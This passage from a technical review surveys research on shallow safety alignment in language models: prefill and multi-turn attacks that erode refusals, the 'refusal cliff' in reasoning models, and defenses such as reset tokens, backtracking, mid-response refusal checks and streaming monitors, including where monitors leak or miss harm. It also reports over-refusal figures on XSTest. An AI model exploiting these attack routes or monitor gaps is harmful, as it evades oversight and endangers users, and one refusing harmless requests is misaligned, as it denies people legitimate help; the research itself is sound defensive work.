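The pattern also appears in models newer than Llama 2 and the first Gemma models. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen et al., 2025) reports it in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) reports that prefilling a response with 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open-weight models, including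 OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. Outsiders can't repeat that test on recent Claude models because they no longer accept prefilled text.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also tested the deeper training on a Gemma 2 model. The training moved the weakness later in the response but did not remove it. After 500 harmful tokens, the model with this training refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the test set, while the ordinary version almost never refused.

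Other methods may affect more of the response. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that training a model to reason about safety produced a divergence that stayed high throughout the response on safety data. But Qi and colleagues point out that divergence shows only that a model has changed, possibly for the worse. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings, and doesn't show that all of a model's safety is a filter added at the end.

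### Where the training pressure falls

Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to training. People who write example refusals don't write half a harmful answer first. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises it for continuing one. Two papers from 2026 express this explanation mathematically.

Young's analysis concerns how RLHF distributes its pressure over the tokens of a response. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first $t$ tokens. Token $t$ contributes

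$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

to the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights. The covariance is zero if every possible choice of token $t$ leads to the same expected harm. Young calls the average squared change in expected harm, $I_t = \mathbb{E}[(h_t - h_{t-1})^2]$, the harm information of position $t$, and proves that the size of the contribution is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$.

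Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 5% of the time and with "I" otherwise. "Sure" always leads to a harmful answer, and "I" always leads to a refusal. Expected harm is 0.05 before the first token, then becomes 1 or 0 and stays there. The first token carries all the harm information, $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$, and training puts no pressure on later tokens. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which nothing affects the outcome.

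Now suppose the model turns back at the second token in one out of ten replies that begin with "Sure". The second token then carries harm information of $0.05 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.0045$, so training can strengthen the habit of turning back. But training also makes "Sure" rarer, and once its probability falls to 0.1%, the second token carries only 0.00009. The model therefore has fewer chances to learn how to recover as it gets better at opening with a refusal.

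Young concludes that more data or better optimisation cannot produce deep alignment under the standard objective. Adding a penalty for failing to recover after a harmful opening would remedy this, which gives a theoretical reason for training on recovery examples.

That conclusion is probably too strong for real models. The pressure is exactly zero only if the opening fully determines whether the response is harmful. Part of the analysis also assumes separate parameters for each position, whereas a language model uses the same weights at every position. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how far training suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses at positions 20 to 100, on a logarithmic scale where zero means no effect. The average was already 3.3 for the baseline, and training in stages raised it to 9.0.

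In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) look instead at supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They use "autoregressive consistency" to mean a model's tendency to continue in whatever direction a text has already taken. In its ideal form, for any small $\epsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model gives each next token of the response a probability above $1-\epsilon$.

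Once a refusal has begun, the model is already likely to continue it. In supervised fine-tuning, the direct push on a target token's score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is 0.99 if the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.01, but only 0.01 if a later word has a probability of 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, these small pushes keep the model's predictions at later positions close to the base model's throughout training.

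They checked the assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token in both kinds of response rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. They argue that a probability around 0.5 is already high for open-ended text, where many wordings would work. But at 0.5 the signal is still half its maximum, so the measurements support a weakened signal at later positions rather than one that nearly vanishes.

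Bach and colleagues offer a third explanation, that gradients weaken at later positions because those tokens depend on longer chains of earlier ones. But this weakening would affect everything a model learns, and models still learn to write long, coherent answers, so it can't easily explain why safety in particular is shallow.

### Whether the explanations compete

Young and Lyu et al. give mostly the same explanation for different training methods. In both accounts, training concentrates on the tokens that decide which way a response will go, and later tokens provide little training signal.

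Young's condition also follows mathematically wherever a model's own responses are predictable. If a model gives one token a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$, the choice at that position can carry harm information of at most $\epsilon$, because the model almost always produces that token. The reverse doesn't hold. After "I can't help with", the next word could be "that", "this" or "your". That token is hard to predict, but all three options lead to a refusal, so the harm information is zero.

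An experiment could separate the two by training a model on refusals with varied wording. The model would have more to learn from later tokens in supervised fine-tuning, as Lyu and colleagues describe, but would get no more information about harm, since every wording is harmless. This probably wouldn't improve safety much, because the model would learn new ways to phrase a refusal without practising stopping partway through a harmful answer.

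Both explanations suggest that developers should train models on responses that have already gone wrong. Lyu and colleagues add that harmful text can also appear later in a response. They trained a model to recover from harmful openings, then placed 25 tokens of a harmful answer partway through a refusal. The model continued harmfully in 18.4% of cases, compared with 3.8% when the same number of harmful tokens came first.

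### The refusal cliff in reasoning models

A model that reasons before it answers can lose a refusal when it starts to reason or when it moves from reasoning to the answer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, studied the second case. They built a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity at one token to estimate the probability that the model will refuse. They trained it on 256 examples from refused harmful requests and ordinary conversations, and it was over 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it to every token of the prompt and the reasoning.

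In models that did poorly on safety tests, the refusal score rose, stayed at about the level of well-aligned models for much of the reasoning, and then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. It was small or absent in better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking.

They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off the 3% that lowered the score most brought the rate of harmful output below 10%. They also made the models safer by training them on 700 examples, chosen from about 40,000 safety examples for having the largest drops. This cut harmful output on a standard test from 32.0% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in another. Training on the full set cut it to 2.5% and 1.0%.

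It is less clear that the probe's high scores during reasoning show that the models intended to refuse. The probe learned from refused requests that were all harmful and answered requests that were ordinary, so it may have learned to detect harmful content instead. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) cites evidence that models represent harmful content and an intention to refuse separately.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found the drop at a different point in two of the same models, both distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. They took internal directions associated with refusal from related models that don't reason, then measured the distilled models' activity along them. This activity fell sharply at the first token of the reasoning, which is usually a word like "Okay" or "Alright". Forcing the models to start their reasoning with a single safety-related word,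 such as "Safety", cut harmful output from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter one.

Both results could be right, since the two groups measured different things, but neither directly measured what a model intends. The interventions are more convincing. A small change at either point made the models refuse much more often, so they must already have had much of what they needed to recognise the requests as harmful. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses no probes. Instead, it cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and has the model finish it ten times, which shows how the chance of refusal changes during the reasoning. Developers can do the same with any model whose reasoning they can see and restart.

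### What the request leaves out

In the failures described so far, the model could tell that the request was harmful. But a request may also lack the information needed to judge it, and better training can't remove this limit on early refusal. Someone with worse intentions could ask the lab manager's question about unstable chemicals word for word, and a system given only those words has to treat both people alike.

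Sometimes the missing information is elsewhere in the conversation, because an attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. Ma and colleagues note that filters on single inputs offer little protection against this. Across five sets of such conversations, Llama 3.1 8B gave safe replies an average of 59.9% of the time and Qwen3-8B 46.1%. Ma and colleagues' method assesses the user's intent at every turn, using the earlier conversation. The version that rewards a correct label raised the averages to 90.4% and 93.4%.

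The models also refused harmless requests more often. On XSTest, a test of over-refusal, Llama's refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% and Qwen's from 7.2% to 26.4%. The attacks were fixed scripts, so the results don't measure how well the models would resist an attacker who changes tactics after each reply.

In other cases, the evidence of harm appears only as the model writes. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues compared models' internal activity on harmful and harmless conversations. Immediately after the prompt, the two kinds overlapped heavily in a two-dimensional plot. They became easier to separate as the response grew, provided that the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn and read the activity there. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences in the full data, so the overlap doesn't prove that the prompts were impossible to judge. But it makes sense that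 a harmful answer is easier to recognise once the model has written part of it.

When an agent receives a request, the available text may not contain the facts that determine whether it should refuse. A request to delete old files from a shared folder seems harmless until the agent opens the folder and finds the only copy of a company's accounts. Refusing every such request would make the agent useless, and no classifier could identify the dangerous one from the request alone.

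## Teaching a model to notice and undo its own unsafe output

A harmful answer is often easier to recognise once part of it exists, so several groups of researchers have trained models to recover from responses that have already gone wrong. The procedure is roughly the same in each case:

1. Collect unsafe prefixes, which are the opening parts of harmful responses.
2. Pair each prefix with a safe continuation, usually a refusal.
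3. Train the model to switch from the prefix to the safe continuation.
4. Train it not to switch when its text is already safe.
5. Decide how much of the abandoned text the user sees.

### Starting again after a reset token

Zhang and colleagues added a special reset token to the model's vocabulary. The model writes this token when its response has become unsafe, then starts a new response. The software returns only what comes after the token. The abandoned text stays in the model's context, where it can help the model write a safer second attempt. The researchers assumed at most one reset per response, which let them use standard training algorithms.

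Each safety example had a request $x$, a safe response $y^+$ and an unsafe response $y^-$. The prefix came from cutting $y^-$ at random points until the classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled the piece unsafe. A very short prefix might contain no sign of danger, while a very long one would teach the model to write a lot of harmful text before resetting.

They began with supervised fine-tuning, using the loss

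$$L(\theta) = -\log P_\theta\big(\text{reset},\, y^+ \mid x,\, \text{prefix}(y^-)\big) \;-\; \log P_\theta\big(y^+ \mid x\big),$$

averaged over the examples. The first term trains the model to reset after an unsafe prefix, and the second trains it to answer safely from the start. The unsafe prefix appears only as context, so the loss never rewards the model for writing it.

They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) with two kinds of pairs:

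- To encourage useful resets, the preferred response was the unsafe prefix, a reset and the safe response. The rejected response was the whole unsafe response.
- To discourage needless resets, the preferred response was the plain safe response. The rejected response was the start of the safe response, a reset and then the unsafe response.

DPO works on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses. In the first kind of pair, both responses start with the same unsafe prefix, so its probability cancels:

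$$\log \frac{P(\text{prefix}(y^-),\, \text{reset},\, y^+ \mid x)}{P(y^- \mid x)} = \log \frac{P(\text{reset},\, y^+ \mid x,\, \text{prefix}(y^-))}{P(\text{rest of } y^- \mid x,\, \text{prefix}(y^-))}.$$

This stage therefore doesn't directly reward the unsafe prefix either.

In the pairs meant to discourage needless resets, the rejected response contains both a needless reset and a harmful answer, so the model can learn to avoid the harmful answer without becoming much less likely to reset. Using a rejected response that reset and then gave another safe answer would discourage only the needless reset. Zhang and colleagues mention this option but did not try it.

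### What the reset token achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B on 12,260 pairs of ordinary responses and 1,367 safety pairs. An equal mix of the two made the models much less helpful without making them noticeably safer. They compared each model with a baseline trained on the same data without resets, using 1,033 harmful prompts and having the models always pick the most likely next token. MT-Bench, in the last column, measures general helpfulness; higher scores are better.

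| Model | Training | Unsafe responses | Responses with a reset | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Supervised, no resets | 10.6% | – | 5.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Supervised, with resets | 9.0% | 2.4% | 4.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Supervised and DPO, no resets | 10.8% | – | 5.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Supervised and DPO, with resets | 6.1% | 60.6% | 4.96 |
| Llama-3-8B | Supervised, no resets | 5.3% | – | 6.67 |
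| Llama-3-8B | Supervised, with resets | 4.8% | 0.2% | 6.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | Supervised and DPO, no resets | 5.2% | – | 6.68 |
| Llama-3-8B | Supervised and DPO, with resets | 1.5% | 49.9% | 7.12 |

After both stages, the number of unsafe responses fell from 54 to 15 for Llama and from 112 to 63 for Gemma. Llama's unsafe response rate fell from 5.2% to 1.5%, making it about three and a half times safer. The abstract instead reports a drop from 6.1% to 1.5%, or four times safer, but 6.1% is Gemma's final rate. Zhang and colleagues kept the abstract's figures in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025.

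Llama Guard 2 filtered the training data, chose the unsafe prefixes and graded the final responses. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the models learning what this classifier flags. Having a different classifier or human raters grade the responses would have been a stronger test.

Supervised training alone barely helped because the models hardly ever reset. Llama reset in about two of its 1,033 responses, although about 50 were unsafe. It had learned how to reset, because it did so two-thirds of the time when the researchers prefilled its response with an agreement to help. But supervised training only taught it to imitate a reset after an unsafe prefix. DPO also trained it to prefer the reset to the harmful continuation, which is probably why the reset rate rose so much.

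DPO also produced needless resets. Llama reset in half of its responses, although the baseline model's responses were unsafe only one time in twenty. Some of these resets may have been necessary, because a model that can discard its text may also begin with unsafe text more often. Others were clearly unnecessary, as when the model refused to write a tutorial on fake news, reset, and refused again.

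On the harmful prompts, resets added about a second to the average wait for the first word of the final response. Throughput, counting only returned text, fell by about 12%. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests, so the slowdown there was small.

Developers can adjust how often the model resets by using a logit bias, a fixed number added to a token's score before the software converts scores to probabilities. Subtracting 5 from the reset token's score, which divides its odds by about 150, removed most of the slowdown and left safety at a similar level. Subtracting 20, which should almost eliminate resets, doubled the rate of unsafe responses. That rate would be about 3%, still below the baseline's 5.2%, so the preference training probably made the model somewhat safer even without resets.

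Zhang and colleagues found that second attempts were almost always safe, so the remaining danger is mainly that the model fails to reset. For example, when a user claiming to be a film director asked for a message threatening an actor's career unless she met his sexual demands, the model wrote the threats and never reset.

The second attempt is often just a refusal, because the safe responses in the training data are replies to harmful requests. A lab manager whose question about unstable chemicals triggered a reset might get a late refusal instead of storage advice. To make the second attempt useful, the developer would have to include useful partial answers among the safe responses.

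### Refusing from any position

Another option is to keep the text and teach the model to break off with an apology. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, used a loss with two parts:

$$L(\theta) = -\log P_\theta\big(r \mid x, \hat r_{<k}\big) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|\hat r|} \log P_\theta\big(\text{sorry} \mid x, \hat r_{<t}\big).$$

Here $r$ is a safe response, $\hat r$ is a harmful one, and $k$ is a random cut point. The first part trains the model to give the safe response after a harmful prefix, much like the training Qi and colleagues used to deepen refusals, so each example contains one switch from harmful to safe text. The second part trains the model to say "sorry" at every position in the harmful response, so a 200-token response provides 200 switches. In both parts, the harmful tokens serve only as context.

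Researchers trained models on 3,000 harmful instructions and 60,000 ordinary examples, then tested them with up to 200 harmful questions under each of six attacks. For Llama 3 70B, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 70.6% with ordinary safety training to 8.8% with this method. Its average score on tests of maths, knowledge and general ability fell only from 81.9 to 81.4.

The second part of the loss mattered most when the harmful content emerged late. In one attack, the model had to complete a piece of code, and the harmful request appeared only as the model filled in the gaps. This attack succeeded 86.0% of the time against the model with ordinary safety training and 88.0% after training with harmful prefixes alone. Training the model to say "sorry" at every position cut the rate to 28.0%, and using both parts of the loss cut it to 21.5%.

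Since this method doesn't delete anything, the user may see harmful text before the apology. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues checked how often this happened by counting a response as a failure if it contained any harmful step, even if it ended in a refusal. The average failure rate rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%, so the model usually stopped before it gave any harmful details.

The method's typical failure is over-refusal. On XSTest, which includes safe questions such as how to kill a Python program, the refusal rate rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. A likely cause is the loss, which trains the model to apologise at every point in a harmful response, even where the text so far is harmless, whereas Zhang and colleagues used only prefixes that a classifier had labelled unsafe.

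Adding 200 borderline XSTest questions to the training data lowered the refusal rate to 18.0% but raised the average attack success rate to 13.2%. The researchers tested on the remaining XSTest questions, which closely resemble the added ones, so the improvement may be smaller on other harmless requests. Developers who use this method should collect borderline examples from their product's users.

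### Deleting only the unsafe passage

Starting over is wasteful if a long and useful answer has one bad sentence. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that writes pages of correct code and then adds an offensive comment. They trained models to mark the bad passage with a special token, repeat the passage, and then write a replacement. Each safety policy had its own token, so a developer could adjust or switch off one kind of correction without affecting the others. A medical researcher, for example, could turn off the rule against giving medical information.

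Repeating the passage takes time, and the training data also made ordinary conversation worse. In a later comparison, a stronger model judged answers from a model trained on this data against those from an ordinary instruction-tuned model, and preferred the latter 71.8% of the time. The original work had reported no decline on maths tests, so a stable benchmark score is weak evidence that a model still converses as well as it did before.

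Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2025) make the comparison in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, which replaces the repetition with a command to go back a given number of tokens. The model writes a token identifying the kind of violation, then the command, and the software deletes that many tokens from the output. The model continues from there, with the deleted passage still in its context.

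The researchers created the training data by inserting harmful passages into good answers from the model they planned to train, so they knew exactly how many tokens the model should delete and how the answer should continue. The quality problem almost disappeared after training, and the judge preferred the trained model's answers 49.4% of the time.

The model was then trained with reinforcement learning on its own responses. Another language model, the critic, looked for violations, and the model being trained received one reward at the end of each response.

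| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe response with no deletion | +1.0 |
| Left an unsafe passage in place | −1.0 |
| Deleted an unsafe passage and continued well | +1.0 |
| Deleted an unsafe passage but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Deleted text that was safe | −0.5 |

These rewards imply a threshold for backtracking. Suppose that the latest passage is unsafe with probability $p$, the rest of the response is safe, and the model would continue well after a deletion with probability $q$. Deleting the passage has an expected reward of

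$$p\,\big[q - 0.2(1-q)\big] - 0.5(1-p),$$

and leaving it has an expected reward of $(1-p)-p$. If the model always continues well, deleting is better once $p$ exceeds about 43%. If it always continues badly, the threshold is about 65%. A builder who considers a missed violation much worse than a needless deletion could change the penalty for leaving unsafe text from 1 to 5, which would lower the 43% threshold to 20%.

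Sel, Keshava and colleagues tested five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on harmful queries from LMSYS, a collection of chat conversations. The instruction-tuned models gave harmful answers 24% to 28% of the time. Reinforcement learning without backtracking reduced this only to between 22% and 25%, while supervised backtracking alone reduced it to between 14% and 17%. The full method reduced it to 1% or 2%. They also tested two of the models on knowledge, reasoning and maths, and the scores stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original models' scores.

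The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning also taught the models to avoid unsafe text in the first place, but their ablation gives this little support. When they stopped one trained model from backtracking, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the 22% for reinforcement learning without backtracking. This is consistent with the training setup, which gives the same reward for writing something harmful and properly deleting it as for never writing it. Blocking backtracking only in the middle of responses raised the rate from 1% to 7%.

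A model trained this way depends on software to carry out its deletions. Sel, Keshava and colleagues propose a small buffer that holds back recent text in streaming applications. If an unsafe passage is longer than the buffer, the user will see the start of it before it is deleted. Anyone who runs the model without the deletion software will see the whole passage.

Deleting part of a response can also go wrong in ways that a full reset can't. The model can delete too few tokens and leave part of the harmful passage, or delete too many and lose useful text. The continuation also has to be safe and fit the text before it. The critic can catch these errors during training, and it doesn't seem to need to be very accurate. With a critic that was right 82% of the time instead of about 98%, the trained models still gave harmful answers to only 2% to 4% of the LMSYS queries.

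### Recovering during reasoning

A reasoning model can go wrong before the user sees anything, and its early reasoning strongly affects the answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and had the other four continue from there. The share of safe answers fell by an average of 36.4% relative to the models' usual rates. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, it fell from 72.2% to 35.1%.

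They then trained models with reinforcement learning, starting some responses from flawed reasoning written by another model. This reasoning leaned towards helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The model earned a high reward only if its final answer was right despite the bad start, and the training loss covered only the tokens after the supplied reasoning.

The model therefore learned to recover from excessive caution as well as from unsafe reasoning. Compared with reinforcement learning on the same requests without flawed reasoning, the method improved average safety by 12.3% on directly harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks, and helpfulness on over-refusal tests by 7.8%. The gain in helpfulness is an advantage over the apology method, which greatly increased over-refusal until the researchers added borderline examples.

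The flawed reasoning came from other models, whose mistakes may not resemble those of the model in training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, used the model's own mistakes instead:

- While the model practises on harmful and harmless requests, a separate guard model labels every token of its reasoning.
- If two tokens in a row get a label other than safe, the software cuts the reasoning at the first of them and stores the prefix.
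- The model later restarts from the stored prefixes, which it practises on before any new requests.
- It earns a reward of 1 for a safe answer to a harmful request or a helpful, safe answer to a harmless one, and 0 otherwise.
- The store holds 256 prefixes and drops the oldest first, so the mistakes stay close to those that the current model makes.

For each prefix, the model writes 16 continuations, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If $R_i$ is the reward for continuation $i$, its weight in training is

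$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If 4 of the 16 continuations recover, each gets a weight of about +1.7, and each of the other 12 gets about −0.6. If none recover, the rewards are all equal, and the model learns nothing from that prefix. Cutting the reasoning where the danger first appears makes it more likely that some continuations recover.

Restarting from stored mistakes also gives the model practice at recovery, which ordinary reinforcement learning gradually takes away, according to Young's analysis. However, the store will fill more slowly as the model makes fewer mistakes.

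Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 3,000 requests. On adversarial requests from WildJailbreak, Qwen3-8B's rate of safe answers rose from 56.0% to 95.1%, compared with 82.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 80.2% for their reproduction of Peng and colleagues' method. The model still answered 96.4% of the harmless XSTest questions, down from 98.8%, and its score on competition maths problems rose slightly.

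They also tested recovery directly by making the models continue from their own unsafe reasoning, cut off at different lengths. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were safe after training on other models' mistakes, again using their reproduction of the earlier method, and after training on the model's own mistakes.

| Model | Mistakes used in training | After 50 tokens | After 250 tokens | After all the reasoning |
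|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Another model's | 38.9% | 21.4% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Its own | 74.8% | 55.0% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Another model's | 72.4% | 56.9% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Its own | 82.1% | 76.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Another model's | 60.4% | 45.3% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Its own | 87.7% | 84.9% | 81.1% |

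Training on the model's own mistakes was better in every case. Recovery was stable across depths only for Qwen3-8B, although Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe it as stable. The 7-billion-parameter model's recovery rate fell by almost half between 50 tokens and the full reasoning.

The trained models don't delete their unsafe reasoning, and they have no special token for changing course. In one example, a user requested an Italian word puzzle whose solution was a way to fool a breathalyser. In its reasoning, the trained model first noted that the request was concerning, then moved towards helping because the user might be a student, and finally returned to the risk of misuse and refused. If an application displays the reasoning, the user can read everything the model wrote before it changed course.

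These models fail mainly by not noticing that their output is becoming unsafe, especially when the danger builds gradually. On a set of attacks that hide harmful intent inside reasonable-looking steps, the two DeepSeek models gave safe answers only 23.5% and 37% of the time. The models trained on other models' mistakes did much worse, at 2% and 10.5%.

The guard model misses dangers too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues checked it on 2,935 pieces of reasoning, with GPT-4o as the judge. Based on their counts, it missed about a third of the unsafe pieces and flagged roughly three in ten of the safe ones. They conclude that it rarely raises false alarms, because it was right 94.2% of the time when it reported danger. But nearly nine in ten of the pieces were unsafe, so even a poor guard's reports of danger would usually be right. The missed pieces matter more for this method than the false alarms,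 because the model never practises recovering from mistakes that the guard doesn't flag.

### Checking again without retraining the model

Any-Depth Alignment, a method by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, gets a model to reconsider its response without changing its weights. Models learn to refuse immediately after the marker that normally opens their turn in a conversation, so inserting this marker partway through a response can prompt a refusal that the model would not otherwise have given. The method relies on the same shallow training that leaves models vulnerable later in a response.

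In the version that needs no training, the software pauses at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the conversation. It adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software ends the original response and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original response. Checking every 100 tokens can add up to 20% to the number of tokens the model generates.

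Without these checks, Gemma 2 9B almost never refused after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. With them, it refused between 79.2% and 93.6% of the time, depending on the set of harmful requests. The checks also restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% at the same point. They worked less well on a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, since they can only trigger refusals that the model has already learned.

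A second version trains a probe to read the model's internal activity at the inserted marker. The model's weights still don't change, but this version needs labelled conversations and access to the model's internals. It detected 99.7% to 100% of the same Gemma responses. It also worked on the DeepSeek model, whose internal activity therefore distinguished harmful text even when its words did not.

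The probe also raised fewer false alarms. It flagged 0.4% of responses to the harmless XSTest questions, while the version without training flagged 6.2%. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, even in long responses, because the software reused computation that the model had already done. A separate guard model took nearly half a second to process a 10,000-token response.

When either version finds a problem, the response ends in a late refusal rather than a corrected answer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that a few harmful tokens may reach the user before the refusal. With a check every 100 tokens, almost 100 harmful tokens could get through. A builder can check more often, which takes more computation, or hold back each stretch of text until it passes the check, which makes the user wait.

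### Where to make the cut

None of these studies directly compares different amounts of deletion on the same unsafe responses. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports a useful experiment in mathematics, where recovery is easy to check. The researchers took Qwen3-4B's failed attempts at problems from the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, cut each attempt at ten evenly spaced points, and had the model continue from each cut 16 times. In the attempts they show, the model often reached the right answer from early cuts, but after some point its success rate dropped sharply and stayed low.

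If unsafe responses behave in the same way, the best place to cut may be well before the first harmful words. Suppose that in the answer about unstable chemicals, the model writes that it will explain exactly what sets them off, then gives the details. If only the details were deleted, the model would probably go on to explain anyway. Also deleting the sentence that introduces them would keep the useful explanation of storage and make a safe continuation more likely.

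A explicit marker between the unsafe text and the new attempt may also help a model recover. Zhang and colleagues left the abandoned text in the model's context, yet the second attempt was almost always safe, possibly because the reset token separated the two. The Self-ReSET models had no such marker, and their recovery rates fell as the unsafe reasoning grew longer. The models and tests differed too much to show that the marker was responsible, but training the same model on the same unsafe prefixes with and without a reset token could test this.

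## Monitoring and correcting a response from outside the model

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change its decoding, the process by which software turns the model's probabilities into text. Any-Depth Alignment does this by pausing a response to check for a refusal, but it can only stop the response. Other methods try to correct it. The developer has to decide what the monitor reads, how often it runs, what score triggers an alarm and what happens then.

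### What the monitor reads

A monitor can read the response's text or the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute for each token. Text monitors are usually separate guard models, such as Llama Guard. They work with any model, including one the developer can access only through an API, but running a second model takes extra memory and computation.

Like the probe in Any-Depth Alignment, a monitor that reads activations reuses computation the main model has already done. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a small network that reads several layers of a Qwen model. Its best version for a 9-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 0.860 at detecting unsafe responses, compared with 0.881 for the best separate guard model. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe responses caught. The network slowed the model's output by less than 3%, while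 adding a separate guard model raised the cost of serving responses by up to 2.7 times. However, the developer has to train a new network for each model.

*NExT-Guard* (2026) requires no training because it tracks features that already exist inside a model. In Alibaba's tests, it flagged 58% of the responses to harmless XSTest questions, but Alibaba chose the threshold itself because no official setting was available.

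### When the monitor runs

A monitor trained on complete responses may perform badly on partial ones. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to classify complete responses, and it passed 93% of the harmless ones. When the model checked the growing text after every token, it passed only 63%. A monitor they trained with a label for each token passed 98% of the harmless responses and caught 97% of the harmful ones.

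Those labels were approximate because Li and colleagues marked all the nouns, verbs and other content words in each harmful sentence as harmful. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with one label for the whole response and gradually estimates where the harm begins.

Frequent checks also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, 16 checks will falsely flag 15% of safe responses. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) found a much larger effect with the guard model Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 0.953 on complete responses in the paper's test set, but when it checked after every sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe responses at some point. The paper's own monitor, trained on partial responses, caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences, averaged over five test sets,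 and falsely flagged 7.4% of safe ones.

Some false alarms are hard to avoid because the monitor can't see what comes next. *FreoStream* (2026) gives this as one reason monitors block sensitive but harmless text. For example, an answer about unstable chemicals may explain what makes a bottle explode just before explaining how to store it safely.

To keep harmful text from the user, the software has to hold back each piece until the monitor has checked it. In Yu and colleagues' design, the model writes the next sentence while the monitor checks the previous one. They estimated that this would add 36 milliseconds to an average response at ordinary generation speeds, compared with 576 milliseconds if the model stopped for every check.

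The developer also sets how much evidence triggers an alarm. Li and colleagues' system stops a response after $k$ harmful tokens. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful responses caught from about 99% to 91%.

### What happens after an alarm

The software can steer the model by changing its activations or token probabilities, or it can backtrack and sample a new continuation. Decoding researchers usually call backtracking "rollback", which is also the word for restoring an agent's environment.

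It is usually better to intervene only after an alarm. In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested contrastive decoding, which lowers the scores of tokens that an unsafe version of the model favours. Applying it to every token cut harmful responses from 12.3% to 6.6% but made the responses almost useless. When they applied it only after an alarm, the harmful share fell to 4.6%, and a judge still preferred the responses to GPT-4o's about half the time.

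Their software hides the latest 40 tokens from the user and runs a guard model every 20 tokens. If the guard finds a problem, the software deletes the hidden tokens and has the model generate replacements, up to five times. It also has to restore the cache, which holds the model's computations for earlier tokens, to the point where the deleted text began. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) adds that the monitor's memory has to be restored to the same point. Otherwise, the deleted text may still affect the monitor's results.

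### BRT-Align

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) adapts the safety value from robotics to language models. Its method, BRT-Align, is named after the "backward reachable tube", the set of states from which a system will eventually fail.

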